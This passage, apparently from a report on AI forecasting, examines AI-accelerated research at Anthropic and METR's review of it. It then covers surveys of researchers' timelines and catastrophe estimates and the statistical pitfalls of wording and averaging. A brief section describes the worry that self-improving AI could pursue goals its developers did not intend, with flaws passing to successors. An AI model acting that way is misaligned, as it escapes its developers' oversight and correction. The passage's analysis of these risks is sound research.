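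2. Better algorithms come from researchers' work and from computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output rises with the square root of the amount of work. Finding improvements two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much work.
3. Researchers find the easy improvements first. To keep up the faster pace for several months, AI has to help more and more, so by now the figure may be around ten.

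Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times. Cotra compares it to a bubble in which a researcher lives through ten days for every day outside, which is far more useful than having ten researchers who must coordinate with one another. Better models would increase the speed-up, which would produce still better models sooner. What she calls a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

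The third step also contains the main reason for doubt. If improvements keep getting harder to find, AI has to contribute more just to hold the pace steady. Progress accelerates only if each improvement in AI adds more research capacity than the next improvement requires. Nobody has shown that this happens, and one year of data from one company isn't enough to show whether it does.

Another doubt concerns the work that AI doesn't speed up. If programming takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times faster, while the other half takes as long as before, a 10-hour task now takes 5.5 hours. The researcher is only 1.8 times as fast, and even instantaneous programming would only double the speed. Readers raised this kind of limit when discussing a model of the speed-up by Thomas Kwa of METR. Some of his colleagues dispute the model's conclusions. Because of this limit, a large increase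 in code doesn't imply an equal increase in research. The limit is a weaker objection to METR's doubling, because METR looked at how good the models became, and any bottleneck had already slowed that improvement. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion too.

### What Anthropic said about its own threshold

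Anthropic had committed in advance to a definition of dramatic acceleration. Under the version of its safety policy in force since July 2026, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. AI, as opposed to more compute, must also be a plausible cause of the speedup.

In its public risk report that August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version that METR read was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but called an overall speed-up above two "plausible". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report. In its *Review of the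 "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold.

Early in November, Anthropic told prospective investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thought Anthropic already had. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this, since expecting the acceleration is enough to meet the threshold. The announcement is therefore partly a forecast, and it adds less to METR's measurement than it seems to.

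### How likely researchers think a catastrophe is

A sudden change need not be bad. The worry is that AI systems might pursue goals their developers did not intend, which researchers call misalignment, and that people would have little time to notice. According to Fortune (2026), the AI company employees who signed an open letter in July 2026 have a central concern about misalignment in AI that designs its own successors. A flaw in one generation could carry over to the next. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* argues that there is no clear framework for thinking about the likely outcomes.

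ESPAI asked about very bad outcomes in four ways. Everyone received a general question, which assumed that HLMI would exist and asked respondents to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each person also received one of three direct questions about extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power by the human species. These were the results in 2023:

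| Question | Replies | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI turns out extremely bad for humanity | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause extinction or severe disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

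Newspapers often reported these results as a 5% chance that AI wipes out humanity. But the direct questions also cover futures in which people survive but have no control, so the chance of extinction alone should be lower. It is also unclear whether respondents who write "5%" mean a one-in-twenty chance, and whether worried researchers were more likely to reply. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the survey may have been biased toward an alarmist view.

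Of the same 2023 respondents, 68% thought good outcomes from HLMI more likely than bad ones. Among these optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

As HLMI came to look closer, researchers seem to have become less confident of an extremely good outcome but not more worried about an extremely bad one. The median probability they gave to an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and 2023. The median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in all three years, and the average fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023.

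In 2023, 55% of respondents said that concerns about future AI risks were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. This is surprising, given that 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Perhaps they had different fears in mind, or thought the public was worried for the wrong reasons.

Forecasters outside the field gave much lower figures. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The experts' 3% is fairly close to ESPAI's 5%, given that ESPAI also counted disempowerment and mostly set no deadline. The gap between experts and superforecasters is harder to explain, because both groups answered the same question. Experts know more about AI, and superforecasters have better forecasting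 records on other subjects, but neither group has a record of predicting extinctions.

At the other extreme are individual researchers who have volunteered their own numbers. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several:

- Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within the next decade at more than 10%.
- Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50%, without giving a period.
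- Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

These figures show that some people who know the technology well are very worried, but not how common this worry is, because researchers who think the risk is negligible have little reason to announce a number.

Researchers give a different impression when nobody mentions extinction to them. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, set out to test whether a public debate full of extreme promises and threats reflected researchers' opinions. The answers told "a very different story" from one of existential fear, the team writes in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat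 of AI?*

The two surveys can be reconciled because they asked different kinds of questions. An open question shows what people think of first, while ESPAI obtained a probability of extinction from everyone, including those who seldom think about it. When ESPAI asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, respondents also ranked more familiar harms highest. False information, such as deepfakes, came first, with 86% calling it a substantial or extreme concern, followed by the manipulation of public opinion at 79%. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked in the lower half. A researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about deepfakes because they already exist.

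### Whether researchers want to slow down

In October 2023, ESPAI respondents were almost evenly split over the pace of AI. Grace and colleagues asked what rate of global progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future:

| Preferred pace | Share |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| Current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

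Slightly more people wanted faster progress (39%) than slower progress (35%).

Three years later, more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping development of the most capable ("frontier") AI models. Sandle (2026) reported the result on 7 November in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. This result and the 35% in ESPAI don't measure a trend, because the ESPAI question concerned all AI progress and had no option to stop. The newer figure also combines people who want a modest slowdown with people who want a halt, and doesn't show how many want each.

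Tech Brew (2025) reported on another survey, in which four in ten AI researchers said AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% said it should. Those four in ten could include researchers who are happy with the current speed.

ESPAI also told respondents to assume that any change of speed would affect all projects equally. In practice it might not, and a researcher who wants everyone to slow down may still oppose slowing down alone, for fear that a less careful competitor will take the lead. The employees' open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), is largely about this problem. By September it had 1,386 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but they don't ask anyone to slow down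 yet.

Signing doesn't imply a particular forecast. Laura Weidinger's comment begins with "If it's true" that AI will be as transformational as electricity, while Jasjeet Sekhon writes of "the coming intelligence explosion". Ilya Sutskever signed but warned that a badly implemented scheme could make things worse. By September some prominent people wanted more than tools. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down on the grounds that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI.

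## How wording and averaging change the answer

The 2023 round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) gives an even chance of human-level AI by 2040, 2047, 2057 or 2116, depending on how the question is worded and how the answers are combined. Most of the spread comes from the wording rather than from differences of opinion among respondents, because the organizers assigned people to the different questions at random.

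### Asking for a year or for a probability

ESPAI asks half its respondents to name years for given probabilities (the fixed-probabilities format) and the other half to name probabilities for given periods (the fixed-years format). For high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the periods are 10, 20 and 40 years. Grace and colleagues kept each respondent on one format throughout to avoid confusion.

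Respondents asked to name years put an even chance of HLMI at 2040, 17 years away. Those given fixed years and asked for probabilities put it at 2057, 34 years away. The published date of 2047 pools the two groups' answers. Fixed-years questions also produced systematically later forecasts in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

The format therefore makes a bigger difference than the 13 years by which the HLMI forecast moved between 2022 and 2023. It doesn't explain that move, though, since both rounds used both formats. Even the longer of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, is shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years.

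The difference is already there in what people typed, before any curve fitting. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the raw answers for HLMI and for full automation of labor (FAOL). These are the median answers from people who named years:

| Milestone | Years until 10% likely | Years until 50% likely | Years until 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
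| HLMI | 5 | 20 | 50 |
| FAOL | 40 | 70 | 100 |

And these are the median answers from people who named probabilities:

| Milestone | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 40 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10% | 30% | 50% | not asked |
| FAOL | 0% | 2% | not asked | 10% |

One group gives a 10% chance of HLMI within 5 years and a 50% chance within 20. The other group gives the same chances for 10 and 40 years, twice as long in both cases.

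Wording also affects forecasts of narrower milestones, such as when machines could do the job of a retail salesperson. Respondents asked for the probability that this would happen by 2043 gave a median answer of 50%. Among those asked instead for the year when the probability would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier. The first group's median answer would therefore have been among the most cautious in the second group.

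Why this happens is unclear. People may take hints from the numbers they are shown. The median HLMI answers of 10%, 30% and 50% look a little like those of someone who starts low and goes up a step at a time. But the FAOL answers of 0%, 2% and 10% don't climb like that, so such hints can explain only part of the effect. Having to name a year for 90% may also make the milestone seem closer, because people must first imagine it as nearly certain.

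Neither format is obviously better. Pooling them is a reasonable compromise, but ESPAI's forecasts are then not comparable with those from a survey that used only one format, even for the same milestone.

### Tasks and occupations

The gap between HLMI in 2047 and FAOL in 2116 is much larger, at 69 years. Taken literally, the two forecasts conflict, but different respondents answered the two questions, so no respondent had to reconcile them. The FAOL forecast reaches 20% in about 2051, when the HLMI forecast is already above 50%. Together, the forecasts imply at least a 30% chance that in 2051 machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, yet there is some occupation that no machine could do.

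Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asks whether researchers really expect people to have machines that do everything better than they can, and then go several generations without making full use of them. For two of those generations, the machines would also be doing the AI research. Few respondents probably had such a future in mind.

One defense of the answers is that an occupation is more than the tasks in it. A head nurse checks charts, orders supplies and talks to families, but also decides which of these to do first and takes the blame when something goes wrong. A respondent who reads "every task" as a list of separate exercises could expect machines to do each one long before a machine could run a ward. In a reply to Bouchard's *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), a co-author of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP)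 report also calls it debatable whether tasks and occupations are equivalent.

This has some merit, but ESPAI's definitions mostly rule it out. Deciding what to do first is a task, and HLMI covers every task. FAOL is also slightly less demanding in one respect, because it requires only that people could build the machines. On a strict reading, then, FAOL should come no later than HLMI, or at most shortly after it.

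The questions that came just before FAOL are a more plausible explanation. Respondents had already estimated when four particular jobs would be automated, along with one they expected to be among the last. With that hard case in mind, they couldn't consistently give an earlier date for all jobs together. People who answered the HLMI question had no such prompt, so some may have thought of work AI was already doing well and overlooked jobs such as plumbing and midwifery.

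If that is the reason, the later date might deserve more weight than it gets, because looking for the hardest case is the right way to estimate when the last of many things will happen. However, respondents may have picked a job where customers prefer a human, such as priest, even though under the definition they should ignore that advantage. The organizers could test this explanation by asking some respondents the FAOL question first, or by asking others to name the last task before they estimate a date for HLMI.

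The remaining difference in the wording is that only the HLMI question tells people to assume that science continues without major disruption. Somebody who fears a world war or a ban on research should give a later date when that assumption is missing. The raw answers make it possible to check how much this could explain. On average, respondents gave HLMI a 34.7% chance within 20 years and FAOL a 12.3% chance. Suppose that the two milestones are really the same, that disruption has probability *d*, and that it always prevents the milestone. Then:

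0.347 × (1 − *d*) = 0.123, so *d* ≈ 65%

Researchers would have to put the chance of a major disruption of science within 20 years at about two in three. If the milestone could sometimes arrive despite the disruption, *d* would have to be even higher. The answers for 10 years (18.3% and 6.0%) imply about the same chance of a disruption within 10 years. Hardly anyone thinks disruption is that likely, so the missing assumption can explain only a small part of the gap.

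A simple misreading may contribute more. The question was about "feasibility, not adoption", but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Requiring deployment would explain a long delay, since firms and regulators can take decades to adopt a machine that already works. If researchers who study forecasts can read "full automation of labor" this way, respondents in the middle of a long questionnaire probably did too.

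The most likely explanation is therefore a combination of the preceding questions and the name, and perhaps also a real difference of opinion about jobs and tasks. The gap appears whether respondents are asked for years or probabilities, so that choice isn't the cause. AI Impacts itself lists inconsistent answers to differently framed questions among the survey's most serious limitations.

Readers mostly hear about the HLMI date. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 results and found seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. Seven articles is a small sample, but the pattern will be familiar to people who have followed the news coverage.

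### From three answers to a curve

The two formats give points in different places, so ESPAI's analysts fit a gamma distribution to each person's three answers before they combine them. Its density is

*f*(*t*) = *t*^(*k*−1) · e^(−*t*/*θ*) / (Γ(*k*) · *θ*^*k*)

where *t* is the number of years from now and Γ(*k*) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. The shape *k* determines whether the chance is highest at once or builds up first, and the scale *θ* stretches the curve in time. The area under the density up to year *t* is the probability that the milestone has arrived by then.

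A respondent might give the three median HLMI answers: 10% after 5 years, 50% after 20 and 90% after 50. A gamma curve with *k* = 1.5 and *θ* = 17 fits these answers well, matching the first two and reaching 90% after 53 years. The respondent never sees the curve, but would probably accept it.

Other answers fit badly because a gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can match two points exactly but not three. The original analysis used the curve with the smallest total squared error in the probabilities. Adamczewski found that in the worst cases this curve runs through two of the points and misses the third. One respondent thought a milestone 90% likely within 150 years, but on the fitted curve the probability was 99.98%. That error is only about ten percentage points, but it reduces the chance that the milestone takes longer than 150 years from one in ten to one in five thousand.

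Adamczewski recommends scoring the fit with the log loss instead:

−Σ [*p* · ln *q* + (1 − *p*) · ln(1 − *q*)]

*p* is the respondent's probability and *q* is the curve's. This formula gives a large penalty to a curve that is nearly certain where the respondent was not. Adamczewski also tried more flexible curves that pass through all three points. Both changes represent individual respondents better but make little difference to the aggregate forecast, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable. The choice of the gamma distribution therefore matters less than any other step in the procedure, although it looks like the most arbitrary one.

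### Averaging the curves

Averaging the probabilities year by year, as ESPAI does, can give a date quite far from the average of people's dates.

A case with two respondents shows why. Give each of them the simplest kind of curve, an exponential (a gamma curve with *k* = 1), in which the milestone has the same chance of arriving in every year that it has not arrived yet. If the person's median is *m* years, the probability of arrival by year *t* is 1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*). Let one person's median be 10 years and the other's 80. The averaged curve is

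*F*(*t*) = 1 − ½ (2^(−*t*/10) + 2^(−*t*/80))

After 24 years, the first person thinks it 81% likely that the milestone has arrived and the second thinks it 19% likely. The average is 50%, so the aggregate forecast gives an even chance after about 24 years. The mean of the two medians is 45 years. Nobody made a mistake, and the same two opinions have produced two dates 21 years apart. (ESPAI's HLMI forecast also happened to be 24 years, which is a coincidence.)

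The averaged curve also rises quickly at first and then slowly, reaching 20% after about 6 years but 80% only after about 106. The early rise comes almost entirely from the person who expects the milestone soon. Once that person is nearly certain, any further rise depends almost entirely on the other person's forecast. An aggregate forecast may therefore rise quickly and then slowly even when no individual's forecast has that shape.

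Averaging the years in ESPAI instead of the probabilities gives a result dominated by a few enormous answers. The mean time until an even chance of HLMI was 1,310 years, and for FAOL it was about 784,000 years.

Another candidate method uses odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. To combine *n* people's forecasts, it multiplies their odds together, takes the *n*th root, and converts the result back to a probability. In an example from Adamczewski, one person says 10% and another says 1%. The ordinary average is 5.5%, and the odds method gives 3.2%. If the second person says 0.1% instead, the ordinary average falls only to 5.05%, while the odds method gives 1.0%. The odds method gives more weight to very confident forecasts than ordinary averaging does, so whether it is wise to use depends on whether that confidence is justified.

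The odds method can't be used on ESPAI without adjustment. In nearly every year, many of the fitted curves are so close to 0% or 100% that they pull the combined figure to that extreme. The analyst can first replace the extreme values with milder ones, but the result then depends on the cutoff chosen. Adamczewski worked out informally that ESPAI's ordinary average behaves like the odds method with every probability below 10% raised to 10% and every probability above 90% lowered to 90%. That is a strong correction for overconfidence, since the questionnaire itself asks people for the years by which they see a 10% and a 90% chance.

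The median curve takes the middle respondent's probability for each year. Conveniently, taking the median of the years gives the same curve. But when a group has split into camps, the median curve is very sensitive to one person's answer. If a third person with a median of 10 years joins the two above, the median curve gives an even chance after 10 years and the averaged curve after about 17. If the third person's median is 80 years instead, the median curve gives an even chance after 80 years and the averaged curve after about 39.

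Opinion about FAOL is split in much this way. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of respondents whose curves were near zero and another whose curves were near certainty. The median can then shift a lot if a few people move from one cluster to the other, and the average is a moderate probability that few people hold. Readers can't see this split from any single date. Opinion about HLMI is more continuous, so the choice between median and average matters less there.

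### The 2024 reanalysis

Adamczewski later produced an alternative headline forecast from the 2023 answers. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a short December 2024 post by Ben Weinstein-Raun, announced and recommended the work but contains no separate analysis.

The new forecast uses the median curve instead of the average, and flexible curves instead of gamma curves. It also pools the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight, treating them as two wordings of one question. The original figures in this table come from Adamczewski's interpretation of the old method, which gives a FAOL date of 2110 instead of the 2116 in the published paper.

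| Forecast | 20% by | 50% by | 80% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL pooled, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The averaged curve doesn't reach 80% until 2843 because it rises slowly for the same reason as in the two-person example, but with more people. When enough respondents give probabilities near zero for centuries, the average cannot reach 80% until some of those probabilities rise. It would be a mistake to quote 2843 as any respondent's forecast.

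The pooled forecast takes 55 years to rise from 20% to 80%, compared with 79 years for HLMI under the old method. In these data, a median curve is always steeper than an averaged one because it leaves out the early rise from the optimists and the slow late rise from the doubters. The shorter span therefore doesn't mean that the reanalysis found researchers to be more certain.

Adamczewski acknowledges that much of this is a matter of taste. He rates the median as having a high impact on the numbers, but his confidence that it is an improvement is "very low". His confidence in pooling HLMI with FAOL is moderate. Pooling prevents anyone from picking the date they like better, but if respondents really do think of jobs and tasks as different, the pooled date corresponds to neither question they were asked.

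Adamczewski most firmly recommends showing how much respondents disagree. In the pooled data, a quarter of them put the chance of automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. For 2103, the middle half of the estimates ranged from 25% to 100%. A band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart.

Even this spread reflects more than disagreement. People who would have agreed if asked the same question may differ because one had to give years and the other probabilities, or because one was asked about tasks and the other about jobs. Adamczewski mentions that expert opinion on the subject may be unstable, which seems at least partly right. A researcher who has never worked out a date has no settled answer and will put one together from whatever the question brings to mind.

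AI Impacts planned to use the new code for later rounds of ESPAI. The code can also run the old method, so results can still be compared across rounds. But if a date from the 2024 round is compared with 2047 and the two come from different methods, a difference caused by the statistics could be mistaken for a change in expert opinion.

### Percentages and odds

Small probabilities raise a different problem, because people may not mean the numbers they write. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, published a test of this using the probability of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, not only from AI. When the institute asked for a percentage, the median answer was 5%, or 1 in 20. When it asked for odds in the form "1 in X", the median answer was 1 in 15 million, as Bouchard reports. The two answers differ by a factor of 750,000.

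The odds version also showed people the odds of some rare events before they answered, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. These examples may have helped people by showing them what a very small probability looks like, but may also have pushed them toward lower answers. The test can't separate the effect of the format from the effect of the examples.

If AI researchers responded in the same way, the median 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome in ESPAI could stand for a belief far below one in a thousand. AI Impacts thinks this unlikely. Someone who believes the chance is one in a million and feels obliged to enter a whole number would naturally enter 0% or 1%, and it is hard to see why they would enter 5%. Many respondents gave 10% or more, which is even harder to explain as a clumsy way to write a minuscule number. People who had thought a lot about the social impact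 of very capable machines also gave similar or somewhat higher numbers than those who had not, though more thought should have reduced any confusion. AI Impacts adds that it knows of only one experiment that has found the effect, and that nobody has shown that answers given in odds are more reliable.

The point about whole numbers is weaker than it looks, because the median percentage in the institute's own test was also 5%. People apparently do answer 5% for a risk that others, given a different prompt, put in the millionths. The distribution of answers is better evidence, because it is very unlikely that everyone who answered 10% or more meant a tiny fraction. Still, the people who gave those high answers have not answered in odds either. Repeating the test with machine-learning researchers would be cheap and would settle most of the argument.

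AI Impacts concedes that many answers of 0% and 1% probably stand for fractions of a percent. This doesn't change the median, which depends only on how many people answered below 5%, not on how far below. It hardly changes the mean either, since if a third of respondents wrote 1% and meant practically zero, the mean would be too high by a third of a percentage point.

### A vote share reported as a probability

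The other misreading, which happened after the experts had answered, concerns the 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 that the institute reported for LEAP's experts in November 2025. The questionnaire described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios and asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each one, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. It did not ask how likely rapid progress was.

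An expected share of votes is not a probability. A pollster may forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote and be nearly sure that the candidate will win. titotal, a pseudonymous writer, worked through the consequences in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025). The following example is in the same spirit. A panelist thinks rapid progress 23% likely. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid". If it doesn't, she expects 20% to choose it anyway, since people's standards differ. The share she should expect is

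0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

The best answer depends on the scoring rule, which few people would have had in mind. The institute scores forecasts by squared error, so a panelist who believes in a 23% chance should answer 36%. If it scored them by the absolute size of the error, she should answer 20%, because that is the share she thinks most likely.

Most panelists surely did no such arithmetic. The question was three and a half pages long, nearly all of it describing the scenarios, and did not end by repeating what to estimate. At least one panelist, a superforecaster, has said that he misread it. Even the institute's staff, in a single report, described it in the text as the chance of rapid progress and in a footnote as the chance that panelists would choose "rapid". Some respondents probably gave a vote share and others a probability, and nobody can now tell which answers are which.

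By early December 2025, the institute had corrected its report to state that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will say that the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario. The announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, now matches the report. The new wording accurately reflects the questionnaire, but we still can't tell what the experts believed about rapid progress, so the 23% should not be used as evidence of when transformative AI will arrive.

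Bouchard also objected to the choice of scenarios. Even in the slow one, AI handles about half of all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots load dishwashers in some homes. No scenario had AI stalling, and Bouchard argues that calling so much progress "slow" could pull people's answers upward. The LEAP author replied that "best matching" also covers anything slower than the slow scenario, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already come true. Both points are fair, but neither rules out the effect Bouchard describes. The only way to measure it is to give some of the panel a different set of scenarios.

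The institute had a sensible reason for asking about votes. People may well disagree in 2030 about whether progress has been rapid, and then no one could score a direct forecast, but anyone can count the panel's votes. Ezra Karger of the institute also argues that it is useful to learn what a stubborn expert expects the others to say, and that one bad question out of 18 does not undermine the report's main findings. titotal accepts the last point and suggests asking for both a plain probability of rapid progress, which shows what people believe, and a forecast of the panel's verdict, which can be scored.

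LEAP's spring 2026 question about artificial general intelligence (AGI) is clearer because it asks for a probability, though still one about what the panel will agree on. A panelist who gives the median answer of 80%, but expects the panel to be wrong one time in ten whether or not AGI arrives, must put the chance of AGI itself at 87.5%, since 0.875 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.8. That difference is small next to the 69-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations, but it grows if panelists expect their colleagues to keep raising the standard for AGI.

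## Who counts as an expert and who replies

However well its questions are worded, a survey collects only the opinions of the people who receive it and choose to answer. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) wrote to people who build AI, and about one in seven replied. Other surveys have gone to economists, practiced forecasters, company staff and the public, who have different knowledge and reasons to take part.

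### Builders, forecasters and economists

A date for transformative AI depends on what machines will be able to do and on how fast firms, hospitals and governments put them to use. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) points out that any forecast of those effects has to predict both. People who build AI know most about what machines can do, because they have watched methods succeed and fail, and some have used models that nobody outside their company has seen. Economists who study growth know more about how technology spreads, including that even very powerful inventions have taken decades to change national output.

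Forecasting is a separate skill. A good forecaster turns mixed evidence into accurate probabilities, so that about a fifth of the events she calls 20% likely happen. The superforecasters in the working paper earned that title either by finishing in the top 2% of a US intelligence agency's tournament or by doing very well on a public forecasting site. Both covered world politics, and success there may not carry over to forecasting a technology decades away. Most AI researchers have no forecasting record. Grace and colleagues say that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and that subject experts have often forecast poorly.

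High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) requires only that machines could do every task, so the relevant experts on when it will arrive are people who build AI and forecasters. Estimating when transformative AI will arrive also requires economists.

But economists learned what they know from steam, electricity and computers, none of which could do research by themselves. Karger and colleagues review growth models in which AI automates research as well as production, and growth keeps accelerating. If those models are right, the slow spread of electricity is a poor guide to AI. Whether they apply depends partly on how well AI can do research, which is a question for the people who build it. So the work can't be neatly divided between builders who forecast AI's capabilities and economists who forecast its effects.

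### How ESPAI found its respondents

The organizers ran the 2023 round in these steps:

1. They collected about 21,800 names of people who had published in 2022 at any of five conferences or in one journal.
2. They found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Of these, 1,607 failed, which left 18,459.
3. They offered $50 to a trial group of 5% and nothing to another 5%. The paid group replied substantially more often, so they offered the money to everybody.
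4. They wrote to each person, describing the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and followed up with several reminders.
5. By the closing date, 3,270 people had opened the questionnaire. Of these, 492 left without answering anything. The other 2,778 make up 15% of the working addresses, and 95% of them finished.

This is a decent result for a mass mailing. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis that predicts a response rate of around 10% for lists of more than 20,000 people. But it still leaves 85% of the researchers silent, and their silence matters if they think differently:

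*error in the average = (1 − r) × (respondents' average − non-respondents' average)*

where *r* is the response rate. Respondents gave an extremely bad outcome from HLMI a 9% chance on average. If the silent 85% would have said 5%, the average for everyone would be 0.15 × 9% + 0.85 × 5% = 5.6%, and the survey's figure would be 3.4 percentage points too high. Doubling the number of invitations at the same response rate would not reduce this error at all.

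The payment and the vague invitation are both meant to make the difference in the brackets small. Money attracts people who have no strong feelings about the subject, and people who don't know that a survey covers extinction can't choose whether to take it for that reason. Recipients could still have found out, because the emails gave the organizers' names and affiliations and linked to earlier rounds. The invitation also said the survey was about "the future of AI progress", which a researcher who thinks human-level AI is a fantasy might well ignore. It therefore protects the survey's estimates of risk better than its estimates of timing.

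### What the checks found

The organizers compared the jobs and publications of random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents, because they could not look up the non-respondents' opinions.

| Group | How often they took part | How their answers differed |
|---|---|---|
| People working in industry | 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Same median risk of extinction or disempowerment as academics, 5% |
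| Women | 66% of the base rate | Less extreme expectations, both good and bad |
| People with at least 1,000 citations | 69% of the base rate | Hardly at all |
| People with a first degree from Asia | 84% of the base rate | HLMI 11 years sooner, and a median risk of 10% |

These gaps change the results little, though they look large. Only about one in ten of the people contacted were women. People with a first degree from Asia made up about 39% of those who gave an HLMI forecast and whose region is known, and would have made up about 46% if they had replied as often as everyone else. Those seven extra people in every hundred, each expecting HLMI 11 years sooner, would make the forecast date less than a year earlier.

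Margaret Mitchell, an ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation. She told Scientific American that such surveys tend to attract junior people, who get less email, and people who want to be heard. The citation figures suggest that she is right about junior people, although senior researchers who did reply gave similar answers. She also objected that the six venues leave out the main conferences on AI ethics. Payments and reminders can't fix this, because they only reach people on the invitation list. The list also leaves out company researchers who never publish.

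The most common suspicion is that people who worry about AI are keener to reply. AI Impacts tested this by looking only at respondents who had given "little" or "very little" thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Their median chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. People who had thought about it a lot gave 9%. Worried enthusiasts therefore did not produce the 5%. (One table in the paper has 71% of those who had thought a lot giving an extremely bad outcome more than 10%. Another table gives what seems to be the same group a median of 5%, so at least one of them must be wrong. The 5% and 9% figures come from separate questions and don't depend on either.)

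This test can't detect people who find the whole subject silly and delete the email. A tiny informal poll suggested to AI Impacts that about 10% of non-respondents might stay away because of their opinions, though it thinks the true share is lower. Suppose that all of these people would put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, and that the other non-respondents resemble the respondents. In the survey, 58% gave at least 5%. The corrected share is

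0.58 × (1 − 0.85 × 0.10) ≈ 53%

This is still a majority, so the median stays at 5%. But if 17% of non-respondents were dismissive in this way, the share would drop just below half and the median would fall below 5%. Nobody has measured what share of non-respondents were dismissive.

### A larger survey with a lower response rate

O'Donovan and colleagues wrote to far more people. They identified 165,226 authors from an online archive of research papers, chose 99,516 at random and invited them in the summer of 2024 to take part without payment. They first reported the results in *Visions, values, voices* (2025).

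The team gives its response rate as 7.6%, while AI Impacts gives it as 4%. Both are correct, because the first is based on the 7,595 people who started the questionnaire and the second on the 4,260 whose answers the team analyzed. By the first method, ESPAI's rate would be about 18%. AI Impacts also notes that the team does not seem to have checked whether non-respondents differed from respondents, and that it dropped a fifth of the completed questionnaires. The team says it kept only those from people who had ticked a consent box.

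The two surveys also define an AI researcher differently. O'Donovan and colleagues include scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. That may partly explain why only 3% of those who named their greatest worry about AI chose existential risk. Another 4% named alignment and control problems, which the team counted separately, though ESPAI's respondents might have had the same danger in mind.

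O'Donovan and colleagues object that ESPAI treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that its probabilities hide how varied and unsure researchers' views are. A higher response rate would not fix either problem. The criticism is partly fair, because ESPAI's headline dates do hide a great deal of disagreement. But ESPAI also publishes the spread of answers. Despite its faults, it is the better source for dates, because an open question about worries can't show when researchers expect human-level AI.

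### Different groups, same questions

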